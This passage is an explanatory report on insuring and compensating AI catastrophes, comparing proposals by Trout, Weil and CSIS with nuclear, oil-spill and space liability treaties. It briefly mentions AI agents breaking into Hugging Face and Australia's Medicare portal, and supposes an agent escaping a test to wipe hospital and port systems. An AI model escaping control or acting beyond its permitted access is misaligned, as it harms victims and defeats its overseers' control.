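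Trout also points to how American reactor owners police each other. Their industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, inspects plants and normally keeps its findings private. When one company's managers ignored its warnings, the institute sent those warnings to the company's board and the NRC, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual that insures the owners' own property, requires its members to belong to the institute.

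A reactor operator decides who enters the plant, while an AI developer sells to millions of people. Under Trout's rule, the developer would pay for a disaster that a customer caused by switching off a safeguard, and the victims couldn't sue the customer. The developer could write contracts that let it recover money from customers, which exclusive-liability rules normally allow. This wouldn't work for a model whose weights are public, because the developer has no contract with most of the users and can't monitor what they do.

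Someone also has to decide which events are covered. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), which compares AI with nuclear insurance, predicts disputes over what counts as an insurable "AI incident" and how much cover each level of severity should get. CSIS cites Merck as an example of how expensive such disputes can be. The drug company claimed about $1.4 billion after the NotPetya attack of 2017, and its insurers refused to pay, arguing that the attack was an act of war. The case settled in January 2024, more than six years after the damage. CSIS therefore wants the law to specify in advance what kind of model failure and size of loss qualify, and which official certifies the event.

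### Charging for risks that nobody can insure

Trout designed his first scheme for catastrophes that are still insurable. For larger ones, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government insure developers. In return, any company training a model above a certain size would pay a fee for each training run.

The government has also charged reactor owners for its promises to cover such losses, but it based the fee on the reactor's power output, so an owner couldn't lower it by training operators better. Trout wants the fee to reflect the danger. If experts thought a training run had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, the fee would be $100 million.

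Experts may have reasons to give false estimates, so Trout would survey them with a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which the psychologist Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert gives an answer and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. The method gives a higher score to answers that are more common than people predicted. Suppose 30% of the experts say that a disaster is likely, but everyone had predicted that 15% would. Using base-2 logarithms, those who said "likely" score log(30/15), or 1. The other 70% score log(70/85), or about −0.28, because everyone had predicted that they would be 85%. People who hold a view tend to expect it to be more common than others do, so each expert should think that her own opinion is the one the group will underestimate. She therefore does best by answering honestly, provided that she expects most of the others to do the same.

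A developer would still gain from a low estimate, because it pays the fee. Trout suggests excluding a company's answers when the agency calculates that company's fee, surveying mostly independent experts, and fining anyone who colludes.

Even honest experts could be wrong. Two official estimates of the risk at the same Kansas laboratory differed by a factor of about 1,100, enough to turn a $100 million fee into one of about $90,000. The method also needs respondents to predict one another's answers from their own private knowledge. AI experts often publish their estimates of disaster, so most respondents already know roughly what the others will say. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

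The fees would help pay for safety research. Developers would choose the projects, and the government would add money according to a formula that favours projects with many backers. The formula takes the square root of each contribution, adds the roots and squares the total. If four developers each gave $1 million to a project, it would receive $16 million, including $12 million from the government. A project that received $4 million from a single developer would get no government money.

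Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argued in a 2024 paper that when an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have been an uninsurable catastrophe, courts should add punitive damages for the risk of that catastrophe. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) combines these damages with strict liability for some AI harms and compulsory insurance for some uses of AI.

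Suppose a developer's conduct creates a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, which is an expected cost of $100 million a year. The same conduct also causes an accident with $2 million of damage about once every ten years. To make the developer bear that expected cost, a court would have to award $1 billion after each of these smaller accidents.

Trout has four objections:

- Punitive damages on this scale may be unconstitutional. The award in the example is 500 times the actual harm, and in 2003 the US Supreme Court said that awards of ten times the harm or more would rarely be acceptable.
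- Some catastrophes may not have smaller accidents that point to them.
- Judges and juries would have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, case by case and with little information.
- A company might respond by hiring better lawyers instead of making its models safer.

The second objection looks weaker than it did in 2024, at least for runaway agents, because the break-ins at Hugging Face and the Medicare portal are the sort of minor harm that Weil has in mind. The objection is still strong for an engineered pandemic, which might come without any earlier accident that ended up in court. The first objection would apply in every American court unless the Supreme Court changed its position.

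### A mutual, catastrophe bonds and a staged backstop

Both men contributed to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, with Trout as lead author, but the report does not settle their dispute over punitive damages. It suggests paying for AI catastrophes through several layers of funding, with ordinary insurers at the bottom and the government at the top.

One source in between would be a mutual, a non-profit insurer that the frontier developers owned together. Because each member would pay for the others' disasters, each would have a reason to demand good safety practices from the rest, as reactor owners do. The mutual could also pay for safety research that no single company wants to fund because its competitors would benefit. But the developers compete fiercely, and they would have to let the mutual's inspectors see their most valuable secrets.

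Catastrophe bonds would bring in outside investors. An insurer sells a bond for, say, $100 million and puts the money aside. If no catastrophe happens before the bond matures, the investors get their money back with generous interest. If one does, the insurer keeps the money and pays claims with it. Since the cash is there from the start, victims don't depend on anyone's ability to pay later, but tying up the full amount makes this cover expensive. Such bonds provide only about 0.5% of cyber insurance cover. Some economists hope the bonds' prices would show how likely investors think an AI catastrophe is. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* is sceptical, because investors know far less than the developers do.

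The report also discusses residual liability, under which the rest of the industry would pay what a bankrupt developer couldn't. The government would pay last, and in exchange could demand safety measures, openness and a contribution to the cost. It could also give insurers summary scores from its secret tests of whether models help to build weapons. No private company could run these tests.

The sizes of the layers are undecided. CSIS says the report proposes about $500 million of private insurance and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. But the report describes the proportions in its diagram as illustrative, and $500 million is also the size of the first layer of nuclear coverage.

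CSIS wants Congress to prepare a backstop in stages. The first step would be a national database of AI incidents, because the government needs loss data to set the terms well. Insurers and developers would then pay a large first share of any losses, and the government would pay only for losses beyond that. CSIS argues that if private insurers can manage alone, the backstop "would never trigger and thus would cost nothing".

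A government guarantee can subsidize companies even if the Treasury never pays a claim. Under the Price-Anderson Act, taxpayers have never paid for a reactor accident at a commercial plant, yet estimates of the Act's value to the owners still run to hundreds of thousands of dollars or more per reactor each year. As soon as the government promises to pay for disasters, the promise changes what companies are willing to risk.

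### Six developers in place of 95 reactors

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) treats civilian nuclear power as the closest parallel to frontier AI. Yoshua Bengio has also called for compulsory insurance on the nuclear model. Henson (2025), in *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, would apply a version of the Price-Anderson Act, the US nuclear liability law, to fields such as health care and self-driving cars. Most accidents in those fields would hurt a few people at a time, so private insurers could probably cover them without such a scheme.

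CSIS gives several reasons why a copy of the act wouldn't suit AI. The United States has about a hundred reactors, at known addresses, under one federal regulator, and a reactor failure causes a single local accident with an obvious source. A frontier model is part of millions of products and business processes that have no common regulator, and a claimant might struggle to prove that thousands of scattered losses had the same cause.

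The small number of developers raises a separate problem for the second layer. The table shows what each of six developers would owe if they split the same $15 billion equally, and what each would owe for two larger sums. Both larger sums come from *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, which puts direct losses in its severe AI scenario at $100 billion and health losses from Covid-19 in the United States alone at more than $10 trillion.

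| Size of the pool | Share per reactor, with 95 reactors | Share per developer, with six developers |
|---|---|---|
| $15 billion | $158 million | $2.5 billion |
| $100 billion | $1.05 billion | $16.7 billion |
| $10 trillion | $105 billion | $1.7 trillion |

Each developer's share of the $15 billion would be about $2.5 billion, or 16 times the share for one reactor. The gap between companies is smaller than this suggests, because many reactor owners have more than one reactor. Constellation, the largest, runs about 21 and would owe about $3.3 billion, more than a developer would. A share of $2.5 billion seems manageable for a company like Google or Microsoft.

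Equal shares would still be unfair to a small developer. $2.5 billion is five years' revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year, the level at which California's strictest rules start, but only 5% of one year's revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion. A legislature could divide the bill by revenue, or by the computing power each company uses for training, which would roughly match the size of the risk.

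A pool of six developers is also more fragile than the nuclear pool. If the accident bankrupted the developer that caused it, a sixth of the $15 billion would be missing, while the bankruptcy of a company with a single reactor would leave a gap of about 1%. The other five developers might also struggle to pay. If the fault lay in a training method they all used, governments might order every frontier model off the market, and the developers would lose their income just when they had to pay, as Japan's reactor owners did after Fukushima.

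At $100 billion each share is still conceivable for the richest companies. At $10 trillion it isn't conceivable for anyone.

### Who would be liable in the first place

A cap, a mutual or a backstop helps only if somebody is legally responsible for the loss, and legal responsibility for AI losses is still in dispute. The US administration is relying on existing law, mostly state rules on negligence and defective products that judges developed for people and objects. A victim generally has to show that the developer was careless, and it is hard to say what a careful developer would have done when an agent breaks into a computer that nobody told it to touch. Congress has drafts to consider, including the CLAIM Act of October 2026, but has passed no general law on AI liability.

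The Hugging Face case shows how little help a victim can count on. CSIS reports that Hugging Face, which had no contract with OpenAI, asked OpenAI for a full record of what the agents had done and for $100 million in computing power to help the wider community defend itself. OpenAI had not agreed to either request when CSIS published its paper in September.

Several states are considering giving developers legal protection if an independent body has checked their systems. Connecticut passed a law in 2026 that sets up a pilot from July 2027, in which the checks will count as evidence in lawsuits. A bill in Ohio would go further by having courts presume that a company with a verified system wasn't liable, unless the victim had clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or of the company hiding a risk. Weil has objected that developers would choose and pay their own checkers, as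 banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. CSIS answers that the states would license the checkers and ban them from owning shares in the companies. Fathom, the non-profit that developed the idea, paid for the CSIS paper.

Ohio's approach would also undermine the insurance schemes. An insurer that rarely has to pay has little reason to inspect the companies it covers, and a backstop for larger losses would protect companies from claims that victims couldn't win.

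In September 2022 the European Commission tried to make such claims easier by proposing an AI liability directive. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in July 2025. A separate revision of the EU's rules on defective products, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, counts software and AI systems as products. People injured by a faulty system won't need to prove carelessness. The rules cover injury, damaged private property and lost personal data, but not businesses' financial losses. Andrea Bertolini, a law professor in Pisa quoted by CSIS, thinks they keep the weaknesses that made the old version "largely ineffective".

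None of these rules requires AI developers to buy insurance or caps their liability. A legislature that wanted an AI version of the Price-Anderson Act would first have to write the liability rule.

### Losses that no scheme can compensate

Money can pay to rebuild a house or replace lost wages. After a death, it can compensate only the family, not the person who died, and a disaster can kill whole families.

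Some losses may also be too large for the government to cover. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Congress approved about $4.6 trillion of relief, the largest rescue in American history. That is less than half of the pandemic's health losses in the United States, by the estimate in the table, and most of it went to keep workers, businesses and hospitals going. The government could borrow so much because lenders were sure that the American economy would recover. They might not be sure of that after a pandemic that killed a tenth of the population, or an attack that left the country without electricity for a year. Without being able to tax or borrow, the government couldn't act as insurer of last resort.

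If AI caused human extinction, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation. Trout notes in a footnote that governments, too, are judgment-proof against such risks. Developers would still pay his fee before a training run, which might persuade them to make the run safer or cancel it. Weil's punitive damages might have the same effect, but only if a smaller accident came first.

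## Compensating victims in other countries

Congress wrote the Price-Anderson Act mainly with American victims in mind, and the terrorism backstops likewise pay for domestic losses. A victim in another country has to find a court that will hear the case and can enforce a judgment against the company's assets. Treaties settle these questions in advance for nuclear accidents and for oil spills from tankers. No such treaty covered the gas leak at Bhopal, and the victims waited two years to learn which country's courts would hear their claims.

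### Bhopal without a treaty

American lawyers flew to Bhopal within days of the leak and soon filed suits against Union Carbide in the United States. In March 1985 India passed a law that made its government the victims' only representative in court, and in April the government itself sued the company in New York. It had good reason to sue there, since Indian courts were slow and awarded far less than American juries, and Union Carbide's Indian subsidiary owned much less than its parent.

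Union Carbide relied on a doctrine called forum non conveniens, which lets an American judge dismiss a case that another country's courts could hear more conveniently. Judge John Keenan dismissed the suits in May 1986. The plant, its records and most of the witnesses were in India, and he thought Indian courts could handle the claims, although the Indian government had argued that they couldn't. As a condition of the dismissal, Union Carbide had to accept the Indian courts' authority. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in January 1987.

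The Indian government then sought $3.3 billion in a Bhopal court. In February 1989, before any trial on liability, India's Supreme Court ordered a settlement of $470 million, about a seventh of that sum, to end the civil claims. Officials made awards on more than 570,000 claims, so an equal split would have been about $820 per claim before interest. In 2023 the Supreme Court refused the government's request for more money from the company.

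American sailors who had joined the relief effort after the Fukushima accident sued TEPCO in California over radiation exposure. American courts eventually applied a related doctrine and decided that the case belonged in Japan.

A Kenyan hospital that sued an AI developer in California would have a better argument for keeping its case in an American court than the Bhopal victims had, because the engineers and logs would probably be in California. But the hospital might still spend a year or two arguing over where the case should be heard before the court considered its losses.

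### The nuclear treaties and Chernobyl

If an accident at a French reactor contaminated Irish fishing grounds, an Irish fisherman would claim against the plant's operator in a French court under the Paris Convention of 1960, whose members are mostly in western Europe. He would have to prove that the accident caused his loss, but not that anyone was careless. He couldn't sue the firm that built the reactor, because the convention channels every claim to the operator, and the court couldn't favor French victims over him. Ireland never joined the convention, but the convention now covers damage in countries without nuclear installations, according to *Fundamentals of Nuclear Liability and International Framework* (2026), a fact sheet from WNTI, an industry body for nuclear transport.

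The Vienna Convention of 1963, which is open to countries everywhere, has much the same rules. The Joint Protocol of 1988 links the two conventions, so that a victim in a Vienna country can claim after an accident in a Paris country, or the reverse, if both countries have joined the protocol. The Convention on Supplementary Compensation, adopted in 1997, accepts members of either system, as well as countries outside both whose own law follows the same principles, such as the United States, Canada and India.

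All these treaties require the operator to hold insurance or another financial guarantee. They set a minimum for the cap on the operator's liability, and countries may set a higher cap or no cap. Many of the sums are in Special Drawing Rights (SDR), a unit that the International Monetary Fund bases on several currencies. One SDR was worth about $1.37 in December 2025.

| Treaty | Minimum first layer | Total with the second layer |
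|---|---|---|
| Paris Convention, with its Brussels supplement | €700 million | €1.5 billion |
| Vienna Convention | $5 million at the gold price of 1963 | No second layer |
| Revised Vienna Convention (1997) | SDR 300 million | No second layer |
| Convention on Supplementary Compensation | SDR 300 million | About SDR 400 million |

Taxpayers fund the second layers. HSF Kramer's *Key developments in nuclear for 2022* (2022) reports that up to €800 million of the €1.5 billion is public money. Under the Convention on Supplementary Compensation, every member country contributes according to a formula based mostly on its reactor capacity (IAEA). The convention reserves half of this money for victims outside the country where the accident happened, unless that country has itself provided at least SDR 600 million.

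These sums are small compared with the cost of a disaster: even €1.5 billion would be less than 3% of what TEPCO has paid since Fukushima. Raising the sums is slow, partly because insurers have to be willing to cover the first layer of compensation. Governments agreed the €700 million minimum in 2004, but it took effect only in 2022. Over that period, British insurers increased the amount they could cover from around €200 million to €1.2 billion, according to World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear insurers provide 'certainty' to support decarbonisation* (2021).

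The nuclear liability treaties did not help foreign victims of Chernobyl, because the Soviet Union had joined neither of the two that existed in 1986. Other governments could still have brought claims under general international law, and some reserved the right to, but none did. The Soviet government argued that other countries had overreacted to the fallout. Many of those countries had reactors of their own and may not have wanted to set a precedent that could be used against them. They compensated their own farmers instead. Britain at first restricted the sale of more than four million sheep, and lifted the last controls in 2012.

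Chernobyl led directly to the Joint Protocol, but the nuclear treaties still leave gaps. According to WNTI, China and South Korea have similar national laws but belong to none of the treaties. If an accident in either country harmed people in a neighbouring one, lawyers would first have to argue about which court and which country's law applied. Nobody has yet tested the treaties with a large claim from abroad.

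### Tanker spills and the levy on oil

The treaties on tanker spills have a much longer record. By 2025 the International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds (IOPC Funds), the London organisation that administers them, had dealt with nearly 160 spills and paid about $1 billion, according to its *Liability and Compensation for Oil Pollution Damage* (2025).

Under the 1992 Civil Liability Convention, the ship's registered owner must pay for pollution without proof of fault, with a few exceptions such as acts of war. The owner must insure any tanker carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of oil, and victims can claim directly from the insurer. The convention channels liability to the owner, which protects the crew, the pilot, the charterer and salvage teams from claims unless they caused the damage deliberately or recklessly. Victims sue in the country where the oil did the damage, and the other member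 countries must recognise the judgment. Under the nuclear treaties, victims normally sue in the country where the accident happened.

The money comes in three layers:

1. The owner's insurer pays up to a cap that depends on the ship's size, from SDR 4.51 million to SDR 89.77 million.
2. The 1992 Fund pays the rest, up to a total of SDR 203 million for the first two layers.
3. For damage in the countries that have also joined the Supplementary Fund, the total rises to SDR 750 million, or about $1 billion.

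The 1992 Fund also pays if the owner has no money or insurance. It can pay when nobody knows which ship spilled the oil, as long as the claimant proves that the oil came from a ship. In February 2021 tar from an unidentified ship washed up along Israel's coast, and the Fund collected £7 million to pay for the damage.

Oil companies and other large importers finance both funds. Anyone who receives more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a member country in a year has to contribute (IOPC Funds, 2025). Governments report each receiver's name and tonnage, and the Fund divides the money it needs by the total tonnage to get a levy per tonne. For its general fund in 2025, it divided £8 million by 1.445 billion tonnes, which gave a levy of about half a penny a tonne. A refinery that received 10 million tonnes would owe about £55,000.

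The Fund keeps a separate account for each large spill. It collects money from companies after the accident, based on how much oil each received in the year before it, and later returns what it doesn't spend. So nobody has to estimate beforehand how likely a spill is. For AI insurance, estimating the likelihood of harm is the hardest part of setting a price.

The levy works because oil is a physical quantity that can be counted at ports, which can't move, and because the companies that receive it own valuable property there. It also spreads the cost widely. The two largest shares of contributing oil received in 2024 were India's 17% and Japan's 10%, according to IOPC Funds' *Contributing Oil Received in the Calendar Year 2024* (2026). The possible damage is limited too, because a tanker can spill only what it carries.

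The 1992 Fund has 123 member states and the Supplementary Fund has 34, according to IOPC Funds' *2025 Annual Report* (2026). The United States is only an observer because it has its own law and fund for oil spills, and China's membership covers only Hong Kong. Some members, including Iran and Nigeria, had not fully reported their 2024 oil, and the Fund can withhold compensation when reports are missing (IOPC Funds, 2026).

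A newer danger is the "dark fleet", old tankers with doubtful insurance that often carry sanctioned oil. If one of them causes a spill and no insurer pays, the 1992 Fund must also cover the first layer of compensation. Delegates at a November 2025 meeting were deeply concerned about the fleet's growth, according to Comité Maritime International's *International Maritime Organization. The IOPC Funds*.

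### Erika and Prestige

The tanker Erika broke up off Brittany in December 1999. The compensation limit at the time was €184.8 million, lower than today's. By September 2009 claimants had filed 7,131 claims totalling €388.9 million, more than twice the limit (IOPC Funds, 2009).

If the money runs short, the Fund must pay every claimant the same share, so it can't pay the early ones in full before it knows there is enough for the rest. Within months of the spill, two of the largest claimants, the French government and the oil company Total, which had chartered the ship, agreed to be paid last. The Fund still didn't know how much the other claims would total, so at one stage it paid only 80% of each loss, as assessed by its own experts. It raised the share once it judged that there was enough for all the other claimants, and it has paid accepted claims at 100% since April 2003, according to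 IOPC Funds' *Incidents 2009* (2010). It had levied £118 million for the spill and later returned £51.2 million to the contributors.

Victims of the Prestige did much worse. That tanker sank off north-western Spain in November 2002 and spilled about 63,000 tonnes of fuel oil, which also reached France and Portugal. Spain's Supreme Court put the losses at €1.44 billion, including €554 million for environmental and moral damage, which the Fund doesn't cover. The shipowner's insurer and the Fund together had €171.5 million. Claimants in the Spanish case received 15.22% of their losses, according to IOPC Funds (2022). Some French claimants got 30%, because their government had again agreed to wait.

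The Spanish court also held the insurer liable for up to $1 billion, although its cap under the convention was €22.8 million. Spain has spent years trying to enforce that judgment in England, where an arbitration award in the insurer's favour is an obstacle (UK Supreme Court's *The Kingdom of Spain v The London Steam-Ship Owners' Mutual Insurance Association* (2025)). The Fund has sued the company that certified the ship as seaworthy, but a French court ruled in February 2025 that the claim came too late. The Fund has appealed (IOPC Funds' *Siniestros que afectan a los FIDAC* (2025)).

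The Supplementary Fund, which dates from 2005, would leave its member countries with less uncompensated damage after another spill like the Prestige. Compensation in those countries can reach SDR 750 million per spill, roughly equal to the pollution losses that the Spanish court recognised in the Prestige case. No spill has involved the fund yet.

### Cosmos 954

A treaty can also make a government pay. In January 1978 the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954, which carried a small nuclear reactor, fell out of orbit and scattered radioactive debris across northern Canada. Under a 1972 convention, a country that launches a space object is liable for any damage the object does on the ground, without proof of fault and without a cap. The victims' government makes the claim through diplomats, so no court has to accept the case.

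Canada spent about C$14 million on the search and clean-up and claimed C$6 million of it. In April 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million without admitting liability. That was half of the claim and about a fifth of the cost, but it arrived in just over three years, whereas the Prestige claimants in the Spanish case waited about 17 years for a court to order the distribution of their compensation.

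Governments accepted this rule when they launched nearly all satellites themselves. The United States would be much less willing to accept unlimited liability for a private company's AI agents. When a government has to claim on its citizens' behalf, it may also decide not to claim, as every government did after Chernobyl.

### A $10 billion loss in three countries

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test at a Californian developer and wipes the computers of ports, hospitals and power companies. The losses come to $5 billion in the United States, $3 billion in Germany and $2 billion in Kenya.

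Without a treaty, a German port could sue in California under American law, and would probably have to show that the developer was careless. It could also sue at home and ask an American court to enforce the judgment. If the developer had $4 billion to pay with, American victims who won their cases first might take all of it, unless the company went bankrupt and a court divided what was left.

An AI treaty modelled on the tanker system would settle the same loss as follows:

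- The developer is liable without proof of fault, and victims can't sue anyone else in the chain unless that party acted recklessly.
- Each victim can claim in its own country, and a single court divides the money.
- The developer's compulsory insurance pays the first $2 billion, the amount of cover that Trout suggested.
- An international fund pays another $2 billion, and nobody owes anything above the total of $4 billion.
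- Each claimant receives 4/10, or 40%, of its proven loss. American victims get $2 billion, German victims $1.2 billion and Kenyan victims $800 million.

The table compares this result with what victims would have recovered under existing treaties if a tanker spill or reactor accident had caused the same losses.

| Scheme | American victims | German victims | Kenyan victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanker treaties, with their present members | Nothing | About 34% | About 6% |
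| Convention on Supplementary Compensation, at its minimum, if all three countries belonged | About 5% | About 6% | About 6% |
| The invented AI treaty | 40% | 40% | 40% |

More compensation would be available to victims in Germany than to victims in Kenya because Kenya belongs only to the 1992 Fund. Victims in both countries would share SDR 203 million (about $278 million), and the Supplementary Fund would then raise the German total to about $1 billion. American victims would have to rely on their national fund. If a country joined only the cheaper layer of an AI treaty, its residents would likewise have less compensation available than residents of countries that joined every layer.

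Victims would probably not receive the full 40% at once. If the fund's managers feared that claims could reach $20 billion, they would have to pay 20% first and the rest later, as the oil spill Fund did when it held back part of the money for the Erika spill. Hidden damage can take years to appear, but the tanker treaties cut off claims three years after the damage, and no later than six years after the spill. The nuclear treaties allow at least ten years, and the newer ones allow 30 for injuries. An AI treaty would need limits closer to the nuclear ones, at least for harm to people's health.

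The Erika arrangement would be worth copying too. If governments and very large companies had suffered $6 billion of the losses and agreed to be paid last, the $4 billion available would compensate everyone else in full.

### What an AI levy could count

The fund in the example has to raise $2 billion, and revenue is the easiest basis for a levy. If developers in the scheme earned $200 billion a year from AI, a single 1% levy after an accident would raise the money. But revenue is a poor measure of danger. The agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal was internal, and no customer was paying for it. Companies that sell AI inside a larger product, such as office software, could also attribute most of the price to the rest of the product.

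Computing power is closer to a tonne of oil, because it is a physical quantity and frontier developers use a lot of it. Suppose developers used 10^28 operations on training in a year, which is a hundred times the 10^26 at which California's rules begin. To raise $2 billion, the fund would charge $20 million for every 10^26 operations. But this levy would be harder to check than one on oil, which a customs officer can measure in a tank, because people outside the company don't usually see a training run. Better training methods would also let a developer build an equally dangerous model with less computing power and so pay a smaller levy.

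A third possibility is to base charges on where AI is used. The oil levy applies to oil arriving in a member country, wherever the tanker loaded it. Oil unloaded in a non-member country also counts when it first reaches a member country by land. An AI fund could likewise charge every large supplier for its sales in member countries, wherever it trained the model. Europe, Japan and India could then collect from American companies even if the United States did not join.

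It would be harder to make those companies pay the first layer, since their main assets would be in a country that hadn't agreed to enforce the judgments. Victims would depend on the companies' property in member countries, or on insurance that the companies had to prove they held before selling there. The tanker treaties similarly require member countries to make sure that any tanker using their ports is insured, whatever flag it flies.

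A fund also needs agreement on what to count. In 1996, governments adopted a convention similar to the tanker treaties to cover other hazardous cargoes, such as chemicals and liquefied gas, and they revised it in 2010. It is still not in force, largely because few governments managed to report how much of each substance their companies received. The IOPC Funds now expect it to take effect in 2027. Crude oil was easier to count than chemicals, and AI services seem likely to be hard to count too.

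### Tracing the model

Laboratories can often match spilled oil to a ship by its chemical make-up. An AI model rarely leaves such a trace, and incident records often don't identify any AI company. An AI fund could partly solve this by adapting the rule for unidentified ships. It could pay a victim who proved that some frontier model had caused the harm, even without proof of which one. The victim would still have to show that the harm wouldn't have happened without AI, which could be difficult if, for example, a hacker might have managed the same break-in unaided.

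Several models may also contribute to one attack. If two tankers cause a spill together and nobody can separate the damage each one caused, each owner is liable for all of it. Applying that rule to AI would help victims, but it would make a cautious developer pay for damage caused by a careless one, and insurers would charge for that risk.

Holding the developer of an open-weight model liable for everything that others do with it might end open releases by any company with assets to lose. If the treaty excluded open-weight models, attackers would use them and the victims would get nothing. The fund could cover those victims without making the developer liable, and recover some of the cost through a levy on the cloud companies that rent out computers to run such models. Some users would escape the levy by running the models on their own machines.

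The exception for war could matter even more. Under the tanker treaties, the Fund pays nothing if an act of war caused the damage. If government hackers used an AI model for another attack like NotPetya, an AI fund with the same exception might refuse every claim, or spend years disputing whether the attack was an act of war, as Merck's insurers did.

### Proposals so far

The International Law Commission adopted general principles on sharing such losses in 2006, five years after its articles on prevention. They recommend that governments make the operator of a hazardous activity liable without proof of fault and require it to hold insurance. If that isn't enough, industry funds should pay, and then the government should make sure more money is available. Foreign victims should have the same access to courts as local ones. In the example, the United States would be responsible for ensuring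 that the Kenyan hospitals received prompt and adequate compensation. But the principles aren't binding, and like the earlier articles, they cover only physical consequences.

Writers on AI have begun to apply these precedents. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* argues that harm across borders is built into the way companies supply AI, so liability rules that stop at the border will become less and less adequate. Besides nuclear and environmental law, it looks at compensation for vaccine injuries. In 2021 the World Health Organization set up an international scheme of that kind for people in 92 poorer countries who suffered serious side effects from the Covid-19 vaccines it helped to distribute. Donors paid for it through a small charge on each dose, and claimants didn't have to prove fault. Payments depended on each country's income per head, so people in poorer countries received less for the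 same injury, as they would from an AI fund that paid for lost wages.

In 2017 the European Parliament suggested compulsory insurance for robots, backed by a compensation fund, but only for the EU. Most proposals for AI treaties are about preventing disasters. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites proposals for coordinated pauses in development, a framework convention and a multinational consortium to build advanced AI. No government appears to have proposed a draft treaty on compensation. One reason may be that the leading developers are based in the countries that would have to pay the most, while most potential victims live elsewhere.

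National law could help compensate foreign victims sooner. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, has written a model bill for American states, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), that would hold frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. California could pass a similar law that also bars its judges from dismissing a case because the victim lives abroad. Texas once had such a rule. In 1990 its highest court let Costa Rican farm workers, who said that a pesticide had made them sterile, sue Shell and Dow Chemical there. Businesses complained, and in 1993 the state legislature restored judges' power to dismiss such cases.
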